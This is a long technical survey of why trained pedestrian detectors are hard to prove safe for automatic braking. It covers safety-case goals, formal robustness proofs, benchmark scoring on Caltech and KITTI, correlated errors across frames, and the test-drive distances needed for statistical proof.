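The difficulty of checking a trained network predated the pedestrian detectors. In *Safety critical neural networks*, Morgan and Austin (1995) wrote that there were no trusted techniques for using neural networks in safety-critical systems, and no "rigid" way to specify them, meaning one that leaves no room for misinterpretation. They thought it tempting to believe that, given such a specification, proving that a network conforms to it should be relatively easy. Paven (1996) derived validation methods for only two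 types of network and tried them in two case studies. He argued that a framework for all types would probably be too general to catch mistakes peculiar to one of them.

Meanwhile, industry used neural networks where a person or another system made the final decision. Lisboa surveyed these uses for the UK's Health and Safety Executive in *Industrial use of safety-related artificial neural networks* (2001). Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003), cite his survey for applications in medicine, process control and defence. They add that the networks had only advisory roles because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for a larger role. An emergency braking system that acts without the driver goes beyond an advisory role.

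Kurd and Kelly, two computer scientists at the University of York, wanted to make such roles possible. They described what a *safety case* for a neural network would have to establish. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Their top goal, G1, is that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in its safety-critical context. Four further goals support G1, and the example of a camera pedestrian detector illustrates how much is needed to meet each one.

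**G2** is the claim that the network has correctly mapped its pattern-matching functions. "Correctly" means that the mapping matches a target function, but no one has specified that function for a pedestrian detector. Kurd and Kelly allow a network to fulfil only part of its target if engineers have dealt with all the hazards of that part. A team might therefore claim only that its network detects upright, fully visible pedestrians within 40 metres. People can understand that claim, but "upright" and "fully visible", like "pedestrian", have no definition in pixels. Kurd and Kelly also wanted an analysis of the individual neurons or weights, because they considered it insufficient to vary the inputs and watch the outputs.

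**Goal G3 is that the network's observable behaviour is predictable and repeatable.** This goal mainly concerns networks that continue to learn in service and may lose something they learned earlier. A detector with fixed weights is repeatable because it always gives the same output for the same picture. The concern returns whenever developers retrain the detector. They can rerun the old test pictures to check for lost detections, but this doesn't show whether performance has worsened on other pictures.

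**G4: the network tolerates faults in its inputs.** A fault here is an input outside the specified set. An engine controller can reject a physically impossible temperature reading, and a camera unit can reject a black or frozen image, but almost any other arrangement of pixels is a possible view of the world. A grey-scale window of 48 by 96 pixels with 256 brightness levels has 256⁴⁶⁰⁸ possible values, a number with more than 11,000 digits. These include images of people in animal costumes and people carrying mattresses, which are not faulty inputs.

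Kurd and Kelly's goal G5 is that the network does not create hazardous outputs. They suggest monitoring or limiting the output, which works well for a quantity such as fuel flow. A pedestrian detector gives one of two answers for each image window, and either can be hazardous, depending on whether somebody is standing there. Checking the answer alone therefore can't show whether it is safe.

G1 depends on the other four goals, so the detector fails it too. These failures show which evidence is missing, but they do not prove that such a detector is dangerous.

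### Fuzzy networks with readable rules

Kurd and Kelly (2007), in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, went on to describe a constrained network that could meet their goals and whose behaviour people can read as rules. The rules are *fuzzy*, meaning an input can match a description such as "high" to a degree between 0 and 1. An invented example for an engine is "if the shaft speed is high and the temperature is medium, set the fuel flow to 0.6".

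A common type of fuzzy system combines its rules as a weighted average:

*y = (μ₁c₁ + μ₂c₂ + … + μₙcₙ) / (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μₙ)*

Here *μ* is how closely the current inputs match a rule, and *c* is the rule's output. An average can't lie outside the range of the values averaged. If engineers allow training to move each *c* only between 0.2 and 0.8, the network's output will stay between 0.2 and 0.8 for every input that matches at least one rule, whatever the training data contain. The network can still learn within these limits. In Kurd and Kelly's design, engineers derive the limits from a hazard analysis of how changes to the rules could cause harm.

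Kurd and Kelly (2005), in *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, had already applied the design to jet engine control, where learning lets the controller adapt as the engine wears. Their test on a simulated engine supports the claim that such a network can be both useful and analysable, although a simulation omits many of the faults of a real engine.

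The approach needs a few inputs that an engineer can interpret. With three inputs and five descriptions for each, there are 125 possible rules, which a team can read in an afternoon. If a rule instead described each of 4,608 pixels as dark or bright, there would be about 10¹³⁸⁷ combinations. A self-organising map can avoid listing them all by placing rules only where there is training data, but the rules would still mean little to an engineer, who cannot judge whether it is dangerous for pixel 2,317 to be fairly bright. HOG features reduce the number of inputs to 1,980 but are not much easier to interpret.

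Such a network could have decided when to brake, using the distance, closing speed and sideways movement of a pedestrian. But engineers could already write those braking rules by hand. They needed a trained component for the earlier step of detecting the pedestrian in the camera image. The advice that car makers should learn from aerospace has the same limit. Car makers can adopt configuration control and careful documentation of training data, but arguments that rely on the meaning of a flight controller's inputs have no direct counterpart for a camera.

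### Formal proofs about trained networks

Since 2017, researchers have developed ways to prove statements about a network's weights. For images, the usual statement is *local robustness*, which means that the network's answer for a particular picture does not change if each pixel gets brighter or darker by at most a small amount *ε*.

The proof is easy for a linear classifier that works directly on pixels. The worst possible change lowers the score by *ε* times the sum of the absolute weights, so the classifier still reports the pedestrian if

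*w·x + b − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) > t*

Suppose that a classifier has 4,608 weights with an average size of 0.002, and that it scores a window containing a pedestrian 0.5 above the threshold. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by at most one brightness step (1/255) can lower the score by at most 0.04, so the classifier still detects the pedestrian. Changing each pixel by up to 0.1 can lower the score by 0.92, so at least one picture within that range would make the classifier miss the pedestrian.

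In a typical neural network, a neuron passes on its sum if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. A complete proof has to allow for both cases at every neuron, and 300 neurons have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) kept this manageable by splitting into cases only when necessary. Later tools calculate upper and lower limits for each layer and split when these limits are too loose. Randomised smoothing instead adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the network's most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and a share *p* of the copies get that answer, no change to the picture smaller than *σΦ⁻¹(p)* can alter the result, where *Φ⁻¹* is the inverse of the normal distribution. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all pixels. With *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 97.7 percent, the limit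 is 0.5.

The table shows how far these methods have come. VNN-COMP is a yearly competition between verification tools, and its 2025 benchmarks still included the image network listed here, which entered in 2022. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used smoothing in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*

| Work | Network | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | Aircraft collision avoidance: 5 inputs and 300 neurons in each of 45 networks | If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, one output stays below a fixed limit |
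| VNN-COMP | VGG-16, an image classifier: 150,528 inputs and 138 million parameters | The label of a given picture survives small changes to between one and all of its input values |
| Carlini and colleagues | An image classifier with 305 million parameters behind a noise-removing network with 552 million | With high statistical confidence, the label of a given picture survives any change of size up to 0.5 |

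A network's size alone therefore no longer rules out a guarantee, although the competition's tools do not settle every question about VGG-16 within the time limit. Carlini and colleagues used smoothing to certify the correct label for 71 percent of ImageNet test pictures. Smoothing also needs many passes through the network for each decision, which is hard to fit into the 40 milliseconds a car has for each frame.

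The properties for images are much weaker than the one for aircraft. A change of size 0.5, spread evenly over 150,528 values, alters each by about a third of one brightness level. A pedestrian who takes half a step changes thousands of pixels by far more. The property for aircraft covers every situation in a range that engineers described in terms of distances and speeds. They could describe it that way because the five inputs have a meaning, as do the inputs of Kurd and Kelly's engine controller. A robustness proof starts from one picture and takes the correct answer from a human label. Even a proof for every picture in a data set would not cover street scenes that differ from those pictures by more than the small changes allowed.

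Some newer benchmarks are closer to driving. Since 2023, VNN-COMP has included a small traffic-sign detector, and the task is to determine whether a patch a few pixels wide can disrupt its detection of a sign. A proof that it cannot could help against such patches, but it would not cover a sign behind a branch.

### Looking inside a deep network

Reviewers cannot determine how a trained network behaves by reading its code, and interpretability research aims to give them another way to do so. Hessami and Sutherland (2019), in *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems*, reported that people in the field considered it impossible at the time to prove that systems with such networks were acceptably safe. They said one of the main reasons was the difficulty of showing how a network reaches a conclusion.

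Salay and Czarnecki saw a practical use for partial answers. They proposed that developers analyse why each test passed or failed, since a detector can be right for the wrong reason. For example, it might recognise pedestrians by the zebra crossing under their feet, pass a test set full of crossings and then miss a person on a country road. A reviewer can spot a bad reason like this without a specification, because everybody knows what a pedestrian looks like.

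Saliency maps, a common tool for this, are meant to mark the parts of a picture that influenced the network's answer. But a plausible map can mislead. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced trained weights with random ones and found that some popular methods still produced very similar maps. Such maps show the edges in the picture and little about what the network has learned.

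Another approach is to look for human concepts inside the network. Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, propose building such concepts into the network and dividing it into modules. Researchers can also search for concepts after training. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained a second network to split a large vision model's internal signals into many separate features, and found that these features responded to more clearly defined things than the original neurons did.

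For a pedestrian detector, this could show that one feature responds to heads and another to wheels, which is more than a reviewer could learn from the raw weights. A reviewer could also find that no feature responds to wheelchairs and ask the developers to collect more pictures. But a feature is named for the pictures in the researchers' collection that activated it most strongly. The developers would need more pictures to find out whether the "head" feature also responds to a head under an umbrella at dusk.

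## Scoring detectors on labelled data sets

Testers can count a detector's errors even without a specification to check it against. Computer vision researchers routinely did this by having people mark every pedestrian in a collection of pictures, running the detector on pictures not used in training, and using a program to compare its detections with the marks. The resulting scores let researchers compare methods fairly, but it is much harder to determine from a score how often a car will brake for nothing or miss a pedestrian.

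### Matching boxes and counting errors

Each label is a rectangle that a person has drawn around a pedestrian, and the detector outputs rectangles of its own. A detection *D* matches a label *L* if the area they share is more than half of the area they cover together:

*area(D ∩ L) / area(D ∪ L) > 0.5*

Two boxes of the same size, 40 pixels wide and offset sideways by 10 pixels, have an overlap of 30/50 = 0.6. This is above the 50 percent limit, so they match. With an offset of 15 pixels, the overlap is 25/55 = 0.45 and they don't match. Dollar and colleagues called the limit "arbitrary but reasonable" in 2009, and later found that any limit below about 0.6 gave nearly the same results.

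An unmatched label counts as a false negative and an unmatched detection as a false positive. The *miss rate* is the number of false negatives divided by the number of labelled pedestrians. Researchers varied the detector's threshold and plotted the miss rate against the number of *false positives per image*. Dollar and colleagues reduced this curve to one number by averaging the miss rate at nine points between 0.01 and 1 false positives per image.

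Other benchmarks used *average precision*. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects found. In its common form at the time, average precision took the best precision *p(r)* that the detector reached at a recall of *r* or more, at eleven levels of recall:

*AP = (p(0) + p(0.1) + … + p(1)) / 11*

Precision depends on how many pedestrians the images contain. Suppose a detector finds 70 percent of them and raises 0.1 false positives per image. On a street with 1.4 pedestrians per image, its precision is 0.98/1.08, or 91 percent. On a country road with one pedestrian per hundred images, its precision is 0.007/0.107, or 7 percent. For automotive use, Dollar and colleagues preferred to measure false positives per image, because the tolerable number of false alarms doesn't depend on how crowded the street is.

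Many researchers had previously scored their classifiers on cut-out windows instead of whole images. This hid errors such as detections of single body parts. Two of the classifiers that Dollar and colleagues tested had also unintentionally been trained to recognise traces of the cutting at the edges of the windows. They therefore did well on windows but badly on full images, and their developers had to correct them.

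### Caltech and KITTI

The Caltech Pedestrian Dataset appeared in 2009. A driver who was not involved in the research drove through Los Angeles for about ten hours while a camera recorded 30 frames a second. Annotators spent some 400 hours labelling 250,000 of the frames, which gave 350,000 boxes around about 2,300 different pedestrians. The best of the seven detectors in the first comparison missed 82 percent of pedestrians at one false positive per image.

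The larger comparison of sixteen detectors, published in 2012, separated the results by size and visibility. The table shows the lowest average miss rate among the sixteen for each group. The last column shows the time a car at 55 km/h takes to reach an adult who appears at the smallest height in the group.

| Pedestrians in the Caltech test set | Lowest miss rate | Time to reach them |
|---|---|---|
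| At least 80 pixels tall, fully visible | 22% | 1.5 s |
| At least 50 pixels tall, at most 35% hidden ("reasonable") | 51% | 2.4 s |
| 30 to 80 pixels tall, fully visible | 77% | 4 s |
| All that counted in the scoring | 83% | – |

The detectors worked best on people the car would reach in a second and a half. They missed more than three in four of the people who were far enough away for a driver to be warned in good time. Dollar and colleagues nevertheless used the "reasonable" group as their standard for comparisons, because results on the harder groups were too poor to be informative.

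KITTI followed in 2012. Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun, in *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?*, describe a station wagon with four cameras and a laser scanner that recorded streets in and around a mid-sized city. KITTI's object detection benchmark had 12,000 images with 40,000 objects, which hired annotators labelled in three dimensions using the laser measurements. The first detection tests used average precision and left pedestrians to later tests. They also excluded objects that were less than 40 pixels tall or more than slightly hidden. The detectors made few false detections but had difficulty finding some objects.

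Scores on the Caltech set improved greatly once researchers used deep networks. *Pedestrian Detection with Autoregressive Network Phases* (2018) reports an average miss rate of 6.45 percent for the "reasonable" group, down from 51 percent in 2012. Part of this gain came from the training data. The network had trained on Caltech images from the same camera and city as the test images, whereas most of the 2012 detectors had trained on a collection of mainly holiday photographs.

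### From errors per image to errors per hour

*Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) describes 0.1 false positives per image as a reasonable working point for a real system. Assume that the car processes 10 images a second, the rate of KITTI's cameras. The detector then raises

*0.1 × 10 × 3,600 = 3,600 false alarms an hour*

If the manufacturer will also accept one false braking in 1,000 hours of driving, the later stages of the system must remove all but about one of the 3.6 million false alarms the detector produces in that time. This figure depends on both assumptions. At the 25 frames a second of Daimler's research car, it would be one in 9 million.

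The comparison somewhat overstates the rate of dangerous false alarms. A lamp post that the detector mistakes for a person counts as a new false positive in every frame, and the car would not brake for a lamp post beside the road. But even if each false pedestrian stayed in view for ten frames and only one in a hundred was in the car's path, there would still be 3.6 dangerous false alarms an hour, which is 3,600 times the target.

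A better detector reduces the gap, but the test set soon becomes too small to measure the improvement. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) extended the scoring range down to 0.0001 false positives per image. The Caltech test set has 4,024 scored frames, one for each second of video, or about 67 minutes of driving. A detector at the new limit would produce only 0.4 false positives in the whole set, so a single false positive exceeds the limit. Even 0.0001 per image means 3.6 false alarms an hour at 10 images a second.

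### When the same error lasts for many frames

Tracking objects across frames was supposed to close much of the gap between detectors' per-frame error rates and the lower rates that safety required. Suppose a detector falsely reports a pedestrian at a particular spot with probability *p* in each frame, and the car reacts only after *k* reports in a row. If the errors are independent from frame to frame, the probability that *k* given frames in a row all contain the false report is *pᵏ*. With *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 3, that is one in a million.

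Errors in successive frames are seldom independent, because the scene hardly changes in a tenth of a second. Let a share *c* of the errors come from a lasting cause, such as a shadow that looks like a person from every angle along the road. The probability is then approximately

*cp + ((1 − c)p)ᵏ*

The second term shrinks quickly as *k* grows, but the first doesn't shrink at all. The following values assume *p* = 0.01.

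| Frames required (*k*) | All errors independent | One error in ten has a lasting cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0010 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.0010 |

From the second frame on, waiting longer uses up braking distance and gains almost nothing. The same applies to missed pedestrians. If a detector missed a person in 20 percent of frames and each miss were independent, it would miss that person in ten consecutive frames only about once in ten million times. But if it misses the person because of a dark coat against a dark wall, it may do so in all ten frames, and low sun shining into the camera may make it miss everybody in view.

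The measurements of the time fit the second column better. Enzweiler and Gavrila found that every detector they tested performed better when they combined its results over time, but many false detections persisted from frame to frame and the tracker did not remove them. If the errors had been independent, two false detections would rarely have fallen on the same spot in consecutive frames, and the tracker would have removed nearly all false detections.

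Long-lasting errors also occur in much newer systems. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a tracker working on laser data that kept reporting a nonexistent vehicle some 20 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. In another recording, a detector combining laser and camera had no matching detection for a real vehicle almost directly ahead for about 16 seconds. The matching rule allows a position error of 2 metres, so the detector may have reported a "missed" vehicle just outside that limit. A rule that waits for a few more frames would not have corrected either error.

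### What an average leaves out

An average miss rate gives every labelled person it counts the same weight, whether they are on the far pavement or stepping off the kerb in front of the car. The Caltech scoring also ignored anyone less than 20 pixels tall, anyone cut off by the edge of the picture, crowds, and figures that the annotators were unsure about. Ignoring them is sensible when comparing detectors, because nobody can say what the correct answer would be, but a car still has to deal with them.

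The size limit means that the "reasonable" score leaves out children at distances where it still includes adults. With Caltech's camera, a person's height in pixels is about 1,000 times their real height divided by their distance. An adult of 1.8 metres is 50 pixels tall at 36 metres and a child of 1.1 metres at 22 metres, so the score leaves out the child between those distances.

Pedestrians with an unusual appearance have little influence on the score, even when they are counted. The 350,000 boxes in the Caltech set show only about 2,300 people, each visible for five seconds on average, so the set has far less variety in coats, postures and walking aids than the number of labels suggests. If one pedestrian in a thousand used a wheelchair, the set would contain two or three wheelchair users, and a detector that missed them all would score about a tenth of a percentage point lower.

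*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier studies in which detectors missed children more often than adults, and people with darker skin more often than people with lighter skin. Its own experiment compares eight detectors on pedestrians grouped by the position of their legs and elbows, the direction they face and which parts of their bodies are hidden. It also tests whether the differences remain among people of similar height in the picture. This matters because a developer can reduce a difference due to size by using a sharper camera, while one due to posture or skin colour suggests a problem with the training data or the features.

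Labels contain mistakes too. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* corrected the labels for the Caltech set and measured how well people do on it. With the corrected labels, the miss rate of 6.45 percent reported in 2018 becomes 4.36 percent, so about a third of the remaining error had come from the labels. Mistakes of this size hardly mattered in 2012, when detectors missed half of the pedestrians, but as detectors improve, the labels increasingly limit what a test can show. A wrong label may also hide a detector's error, for instance if the annotator and the detector both overlooked the same person in the shade.

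### From the data set to the road

A detector's test score applies on the road when each kind of scene occurs as often there as in the test set. A hypothetical detector misses 10 percent of pedestrians by day and 60 percent at night. On a test set with 2 percent night scenes, it misses 11 percent overall. If the car drives at night 30 percent of the time, it will miss 25 percent, although its miss rates by day and at night have not changed. This change in the mix of scenes is called *distribution shift*. Testers can correct for it by reweighting the results if they know which conditions matter and have labelled them, but they cannot do this for a condition that is missing from the test set.

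The comparison of sixteen detectors shows how large the effect could be. One of the best, trained on the holiday photographs, missed 22 percent of pedestrians in other pictures from that collection, 56 percent in Los Angeles and 69 percent in a similar data set from Japan. Unfamiliar scenes explain only part of the difference, because the people in the photographs were larger and so easier to detect, and the Japanese recordings had lower image quality. The order of the detectors stayed fairly stable from one set to another, so benchmarks could help engineers choose a detector even where they gave a poor estimate of its miss rate in service.

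KITTI showed a similar problem in stereo matching. A method that ranked high on an earlier benchmark of laboratory scenes got 20 percent of pixels wrong on KITTI, while the best method got 4.7 percent wrong. Geiger and colleagues suspected that developers had fitted their methods too closely to a few test pictures. Their own selection was also skewed, since they removed badly lit scenes such as tunnels from the stereo test.

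One possible safeguard is a monitor that detects when a scene is unlike the training data, so that the car can slow down or alert the driver. Researchers commonly compare such monitors at a setting that accepts 95 percent of familiar images. At 10 images a second, that setting would reject a familiar image every two seconds on average. A setting that accepts more images reduces these false alarms but lets more unfamiliar scenes through, the same trade-off as with the pedestrian detector. Testing the monitor also requires examples of unfamiliar scenes, and testers can only collect the kinds they have thought of.

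### Adversarial examples

In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that changes too small for people to notice could make a deep network misclassify pictures it had classified correctly. For each picture, they searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a chosen wrong answer. Networks with a different structure or different training data also misclassified many of the altered pictures, which the paper called adversarial examples.

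The result undermined testers' usual assumption that a detector which finds a pedestrian in a test picture will also find her in a nearly identical one. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are so improbable that test sets rarely contain them, yet lie close to almost every test picture. A network can therefore have an excellent average score even though most of the pictures it gets right could be changed very slightly to make it fail.

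Cars are unlikely to meet adversarial examples by chance. Rain and sensor noise change pixels more or less at random, and a random change is very unlikely to match one found by deliberate search. Adversarial examples matter most where somebody intends to deceive the car, and as a warning against assuming that a detector that handles a tested picture will also handle very similar ones. Linear classifiers have the same weakness, as the earlier calculation showed. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) still lists it among the basic limits of learned perception.

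### Weighting errors by their danger

Researchers have tried to improve the score by giving dangerous errors more weight. The metric in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) accounts for an object's speed, direction, distance and size, and for the damage a collision could cause. *EPSM* (2025) scores object and lane detection together, because a lane error can change which objects are dangerous.

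If a lorry is 20 metres ahead, a detector that places it at 19 metres and one that places it at 21 metres may have the same overlap with the label, but only the second makes the car brake too late. Liao and colleagues use a metric that lowers the score when the predicted box leaves part of the object uncovered, as seen from the car, or lies farther away than the object. They compared detectors' scores with the collision rates of simulated cars and found a correlation of 0.699 for average precision and 0.925 for a combined score that includes the new metric. The combined score is a much better guide for choosing between detectors, at least in that simulator, but it doesn't measure how often a real car will crash.

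Liao and colleagues also used this idea in training a network that detects objects and plans a path. They added a penalty for errors on the side of an object nearest to the car. On recorded drives, the share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111 to 0.078 percent, averaged over ten training runs. The network's general detection score also fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5 percent, so a team that relied on that score would have picked the version with more collisions.

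Kaul and colleagues convert each error into the braking it would cause or require. For a false obstacle standing still at distance *R*, a car with speed *v* and reaction time *t* needs a deceleration of

*a = v² / (2(R − vt))*

At 8 m/s, with the obstacle 25 metres ahead and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, stopping in time requires a gentle deceleration of 1.4 m/s². The metric multiplies the average deceleration by the duration of the error, so a persistent phantom obstacle scores high even if it never requires hard braking. The phantom that lasted 19 seconds scored 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h of needless slowing. For a missed object, the metric records the hardest braking needed at any moment.

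Between 65 and 93 percent of the errors in the tests fell below the thresholds set for critical errors. Counting errors could also rank systems in the wrong order. On one data set, the first of two systems detected fewer nonexistent cars than the second (36,239 against 40,172), but its errors lasted longer and caused one and a half times as much needless braking in total. On another data set, the second system caused more needless braking.

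These figures overstate the possible danger because the method's test for a possible collision ignores lanes, so it can include an oncoming car on the other side of the road. On the first data set, about 90 percent of the missed cars that the method rated critical were outside the test vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the metrics to find failures that deserve a closer look, but advise against using them to certify a system.

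## Proving safety by test driving

Manufacturers could not work out from data-set scores how often their cars would brake unnecessarily, so they drove the cars and counted how often it happened. The final evidence for a driver assistance system usually came from an endurance test, in which drivers covered a long distance on public roads while recorders stored the sensor data and the system's reactions. *How to Address the Approval Trap for Autonomous Vehicles* (Winner, Graupner and Wachenfeld, 2015) gives the usual distance as 1 to 10 million km.

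### Counting activations and replaying recordings

Weitzel and colleagues reproduce the counts from a test of Mercedes systems in which more than 1,000 drivers covered about 2 million km.

| System | Distance between activations |
|---|---|
| Lane-keeping assistant | 12 to 20 km |
| Distance warning | 170 to 250 km |
| Brake assistant that strengthens the driver's own braking | 10,000 to 20,000 km |
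| Automatic brake, first stage | 50,000 to 100,000 km |
| Automatic brake, second stage | No activation in the whole test |

The test produced the most data on the systems that mattered least for safety. The engineers could study at least 100,000 activations of the lane-keeping assistant, but only 20 to 40 of the first braking stage. The second stage, which brakes hardest and can do the most harm, never activated.

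Engineers could reuse the kilometres they had recorded by feeding the stored sensor data into a new version of the software and checking whether it now braked where the old version had not. This works well for finding needless braking, because the recording is realistic up to the moment the brake would act. After that it is unrealistic, because the recorded car drove on and the traffic behind it never had to react. A new camera or a different mounting position also makes old recordings less useful. Spanfelner and colleagues add that even a database of thousands of hours contains only a very small part of the possible driving situations.

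It is also unclear which roads and weather a test should include. Weitzel (2013) knew of no representative collection of driving situations for Germany. Weather records show how many days have snow, but not how many kilometres are driven in it, because people cancel some trips when it snows and drive more slowly on others. A test for a car sold throughout Europe must also cover regions with unusual roads.

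### What a drive without an accident proves

Suppose that a system makes dangerous errors at an average rate of *r* per kilometre, and that each error is independent of the others. The Poisson distribution then gives the probability of driving *n* kilometres without one:

*P(no error) = e^(−rn)*

If *r* were 3/*n*, this probability would be e⁻³, or about 5 percent. After *n* kilometres without an error, engineers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*. In the Mercedes test, the second braking stage did not activate in 2 million km, so they can say with the same confidence that it activates less than once in about 670,000 km. A fleet covering a billion kilometres a year could still brake hard almost 1,500 times a year, counting both justified and unjustified braking.

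Germany has one fatal accident per 210 million km, according to Winner and colleagues. By the bound above, a manufacturer that wants to show its self-driving car is at least as safe as a human driver would have to test it for three times that distance, 630 million km, without a fatal accident. But a car exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5 percent chance of doing so. The manufacturer can allow for some accidents by planning a longer test, as the following calculation shows.

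| Fatal accidents allowed in the test | Distance needed | Safety needed for an even chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 630 million km | 4.3 times that of human drivers |
| 1 | 1.0 billion km | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 1.3 billion km | 2.4 times |
| 4 | 1.9 billion km | 2.0 times |

A car twice as safe as human drivers must be driven almost 2 billion km to have a 50% chance of proving that it is no worse than they are. Winner and colleagues arrive at about the same figure, which is ten times the average distance between fatal accidents.

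### 2.4 billion kilometres for an emergency brake

The figures above are for cars that drive themselves. In 2014, Weitzel and colleagues made a similar estimate for a much more modest system, an emergency brake that prevents rear-end collisions. They started from the 306,266 accidents with injuries in Germany in 2011 and assumed that a quarter were rear-end collisions, which gives about 76,500. They assumed that three quarters of these happened at speeds and in weather the system could handle, and that it would reliably prevent half of those. That leaves nearly 29,000 preventable accidents.

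German cars covered 615 billion km a year, so there was one such accident for every 21 million km. Weitzel and colleagues counted only the driving in which the system could be useful, and calculated an average of one justified braking intervention per 7.5 million km, which was already a large test distance by the standards of the time.

To prove the benefit, they wanted to show with 95 percent confidence that the system at least halves the rate of these accidents. Call the number of accidents expected without the system *λ*, so that *λ*/2 is the number expected with it. Both numbers vary by chance, and the test must be long enough to keep the two ranges apart. With the usual approximation, in which a count varies by about its square root, the limit is where

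*λ − 1.645√λ = λ/2 + 1.645√(λ/2)*

This gives *λ* ≈ 31.5. Multiplied by 7.5 million km, it reproduces the 236 million km that Weitzel and colleagues give.

For wrongful interventions, they also had to assume how much harm is acceptable in return for the benefit. They set the difference between the two at a factor of ten, roughly the step in risk between neighbouring levels in standards such as ISO 26262. This makes the test at least ten times longer, or 2.4 billion km, which is the distance 168,000 German cars cover in a year at the average of 14,300 km each.

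The factor of ten is a choice, and the required distance is proportional to it. The distance depends just as much on the statistical method. If a manufacturer only had to show that wrongful interventions occur less than once in 75 million km, the bound of 3/*n* would require 225 million km without one. The calculation also compares wrongful interventions with prevented injuries, although most needless braking injures nobody. If only one in a hundred wrongful interventions hurt someone, the brake could intervene wrongly a hundred times as often and cause the same harm, and a much shorter test could measure that rate. But the manufacturer would then have to prove the one-in-a-hundred figure, which depends on how close the car behind is and how quickly its driver reacts. So 2.4 billion km is best read as an order of magnitude, though even a hundredth of it, 24 million km, is longer than the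 usual tests.

### How safe is safe enough?

Engineers cannot calculate the required test distance until someone has decided what rate of harm is acceptable. In a 2009 workshop paper, *Wie sicher ist sicher genug?* ("How safe is safe enough?"), Ebel, Wilhelm and colleagues from Bosch aimed to derive limits for functional insufficiencies from the risk that society already accepts.

The limit can be set in several ways, with very different results. One is to require that a machine be no more dangerous than the human drivers it replaces, which led to the 630 million km above. Another, from railway engineering, is called *minimum endogenous mortality*. It starts from the lowest death rate of any age group. This is the rate for children between about 5 and 15, of whom roughly 2 in 10,000 die each year. A new technical system may add no more than a twentieth of this to anybody's risk, or one death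 per 100,000 people a year. For someone who travels 14,300 km a year by car, that is one death in 1.4 billion km. Showing this by driving without a death would take 4.3 billion km, about seven times the distance needed for the comparison with human drivers.

In 2010, Ebel and colleagues proposed assessing technical faults and functional insufficiencies on a common scale, since either can cause the same needless stop. Weitzel and colleagues note that the proposal itself questioned whether the same limit should apply to both. Faults are probably rarer, so drivers get less practice dealing with them.

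Weitzel and colleagues favoured judging a system by the ratio of accidents it causes to accidents it prevents. This ratio should be far below one for every group of people that can sensibly be distinguished, because a low overall ratio can hide harm to one group. An emergency brake might, for example, prevent ten injuries to car occupants for each one it causes, yet cause more injuries among motorcyclists than it prevents, because motorcyclists are more likely to hit a car that stops without reason.

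The ratio also doesn't show how many accidents a system prevents. A manufacturer that is unsure of the risk may switch the brake off above a certain speed, which can leave the ratio unchanged while the brake saves fewer people. Weitzel and colleagues therefore wanted the absolute numbers as well. They also pointed to a fairness problem, since the individual suffers the accident while society as a whole benefits from fewer accidents.

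Spanfelner and colleagues found that ISO 26262 mentions a failure rate for the whole system that includes systematic faults, but gives no guidance on handling errors caused by an insufficient model of the surroundings. Each manufacturer therefore had to choose its own limit and could expect to defend it in court after an accident.

### The approval trap

According to Weitzel and colleagues, a 2010 publication by Winner and others described the *Freigabefalle*, or approval trap, for fully automated driving. Developers may finish a self-driving car that is safer than human drivers and still be unable to release it, because they can't prove it is safer. Customers would soon drive the distance needed to prove it, but only after the release. Weitzel and colleagues call this a dilemma of causality. They think extensive test drives under customer-like conditions can resolve it for driver assistance,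 though at great expense.

Winner and colleagues considered an objection to their own argument, that ordinary cars go on sale without billions of test kilometres. They answered that the approval of an ordinary car covers how it responds to the steering wheel and pedals, while a separately licensed human driver watches the traffic, predicts what others will do and chooses a path. In a self-driving car the machine also does the driver's tasks, and no existing approval covers them.

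Human drivers also set a high standard. Winner and colleagues assume that a person drives 14,000 km a year for 55 years, or 770,000 km in total. This driver is involved in a reported accident every 340,000 km and causes 60 percent of them, or 1.4 accidents in a lifetime. Only about one driver in 450 ever causes a fatal accident. German motorways have one fatal accident per 660 million km. A car that drives itself only on motorways would therefore need a test three times as long as one for all roads, even though motorway driving is easier.

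Computer scientists had already met this problem in aviation. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers software that must not fail more than about once in a billion hours. By the bound above, a single test computer would have to run for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure, and a thousand computers would still need about 340 years. Butler and Finelli found that *reliability growth models*, which extrapolate from the falling rate of failures as programmers remove faults, also require too much testing. They also considered running several independently written programs side by side, but this helps only if the programs fail independently, which nobody can confirm at such low failure rates without equally long tests.

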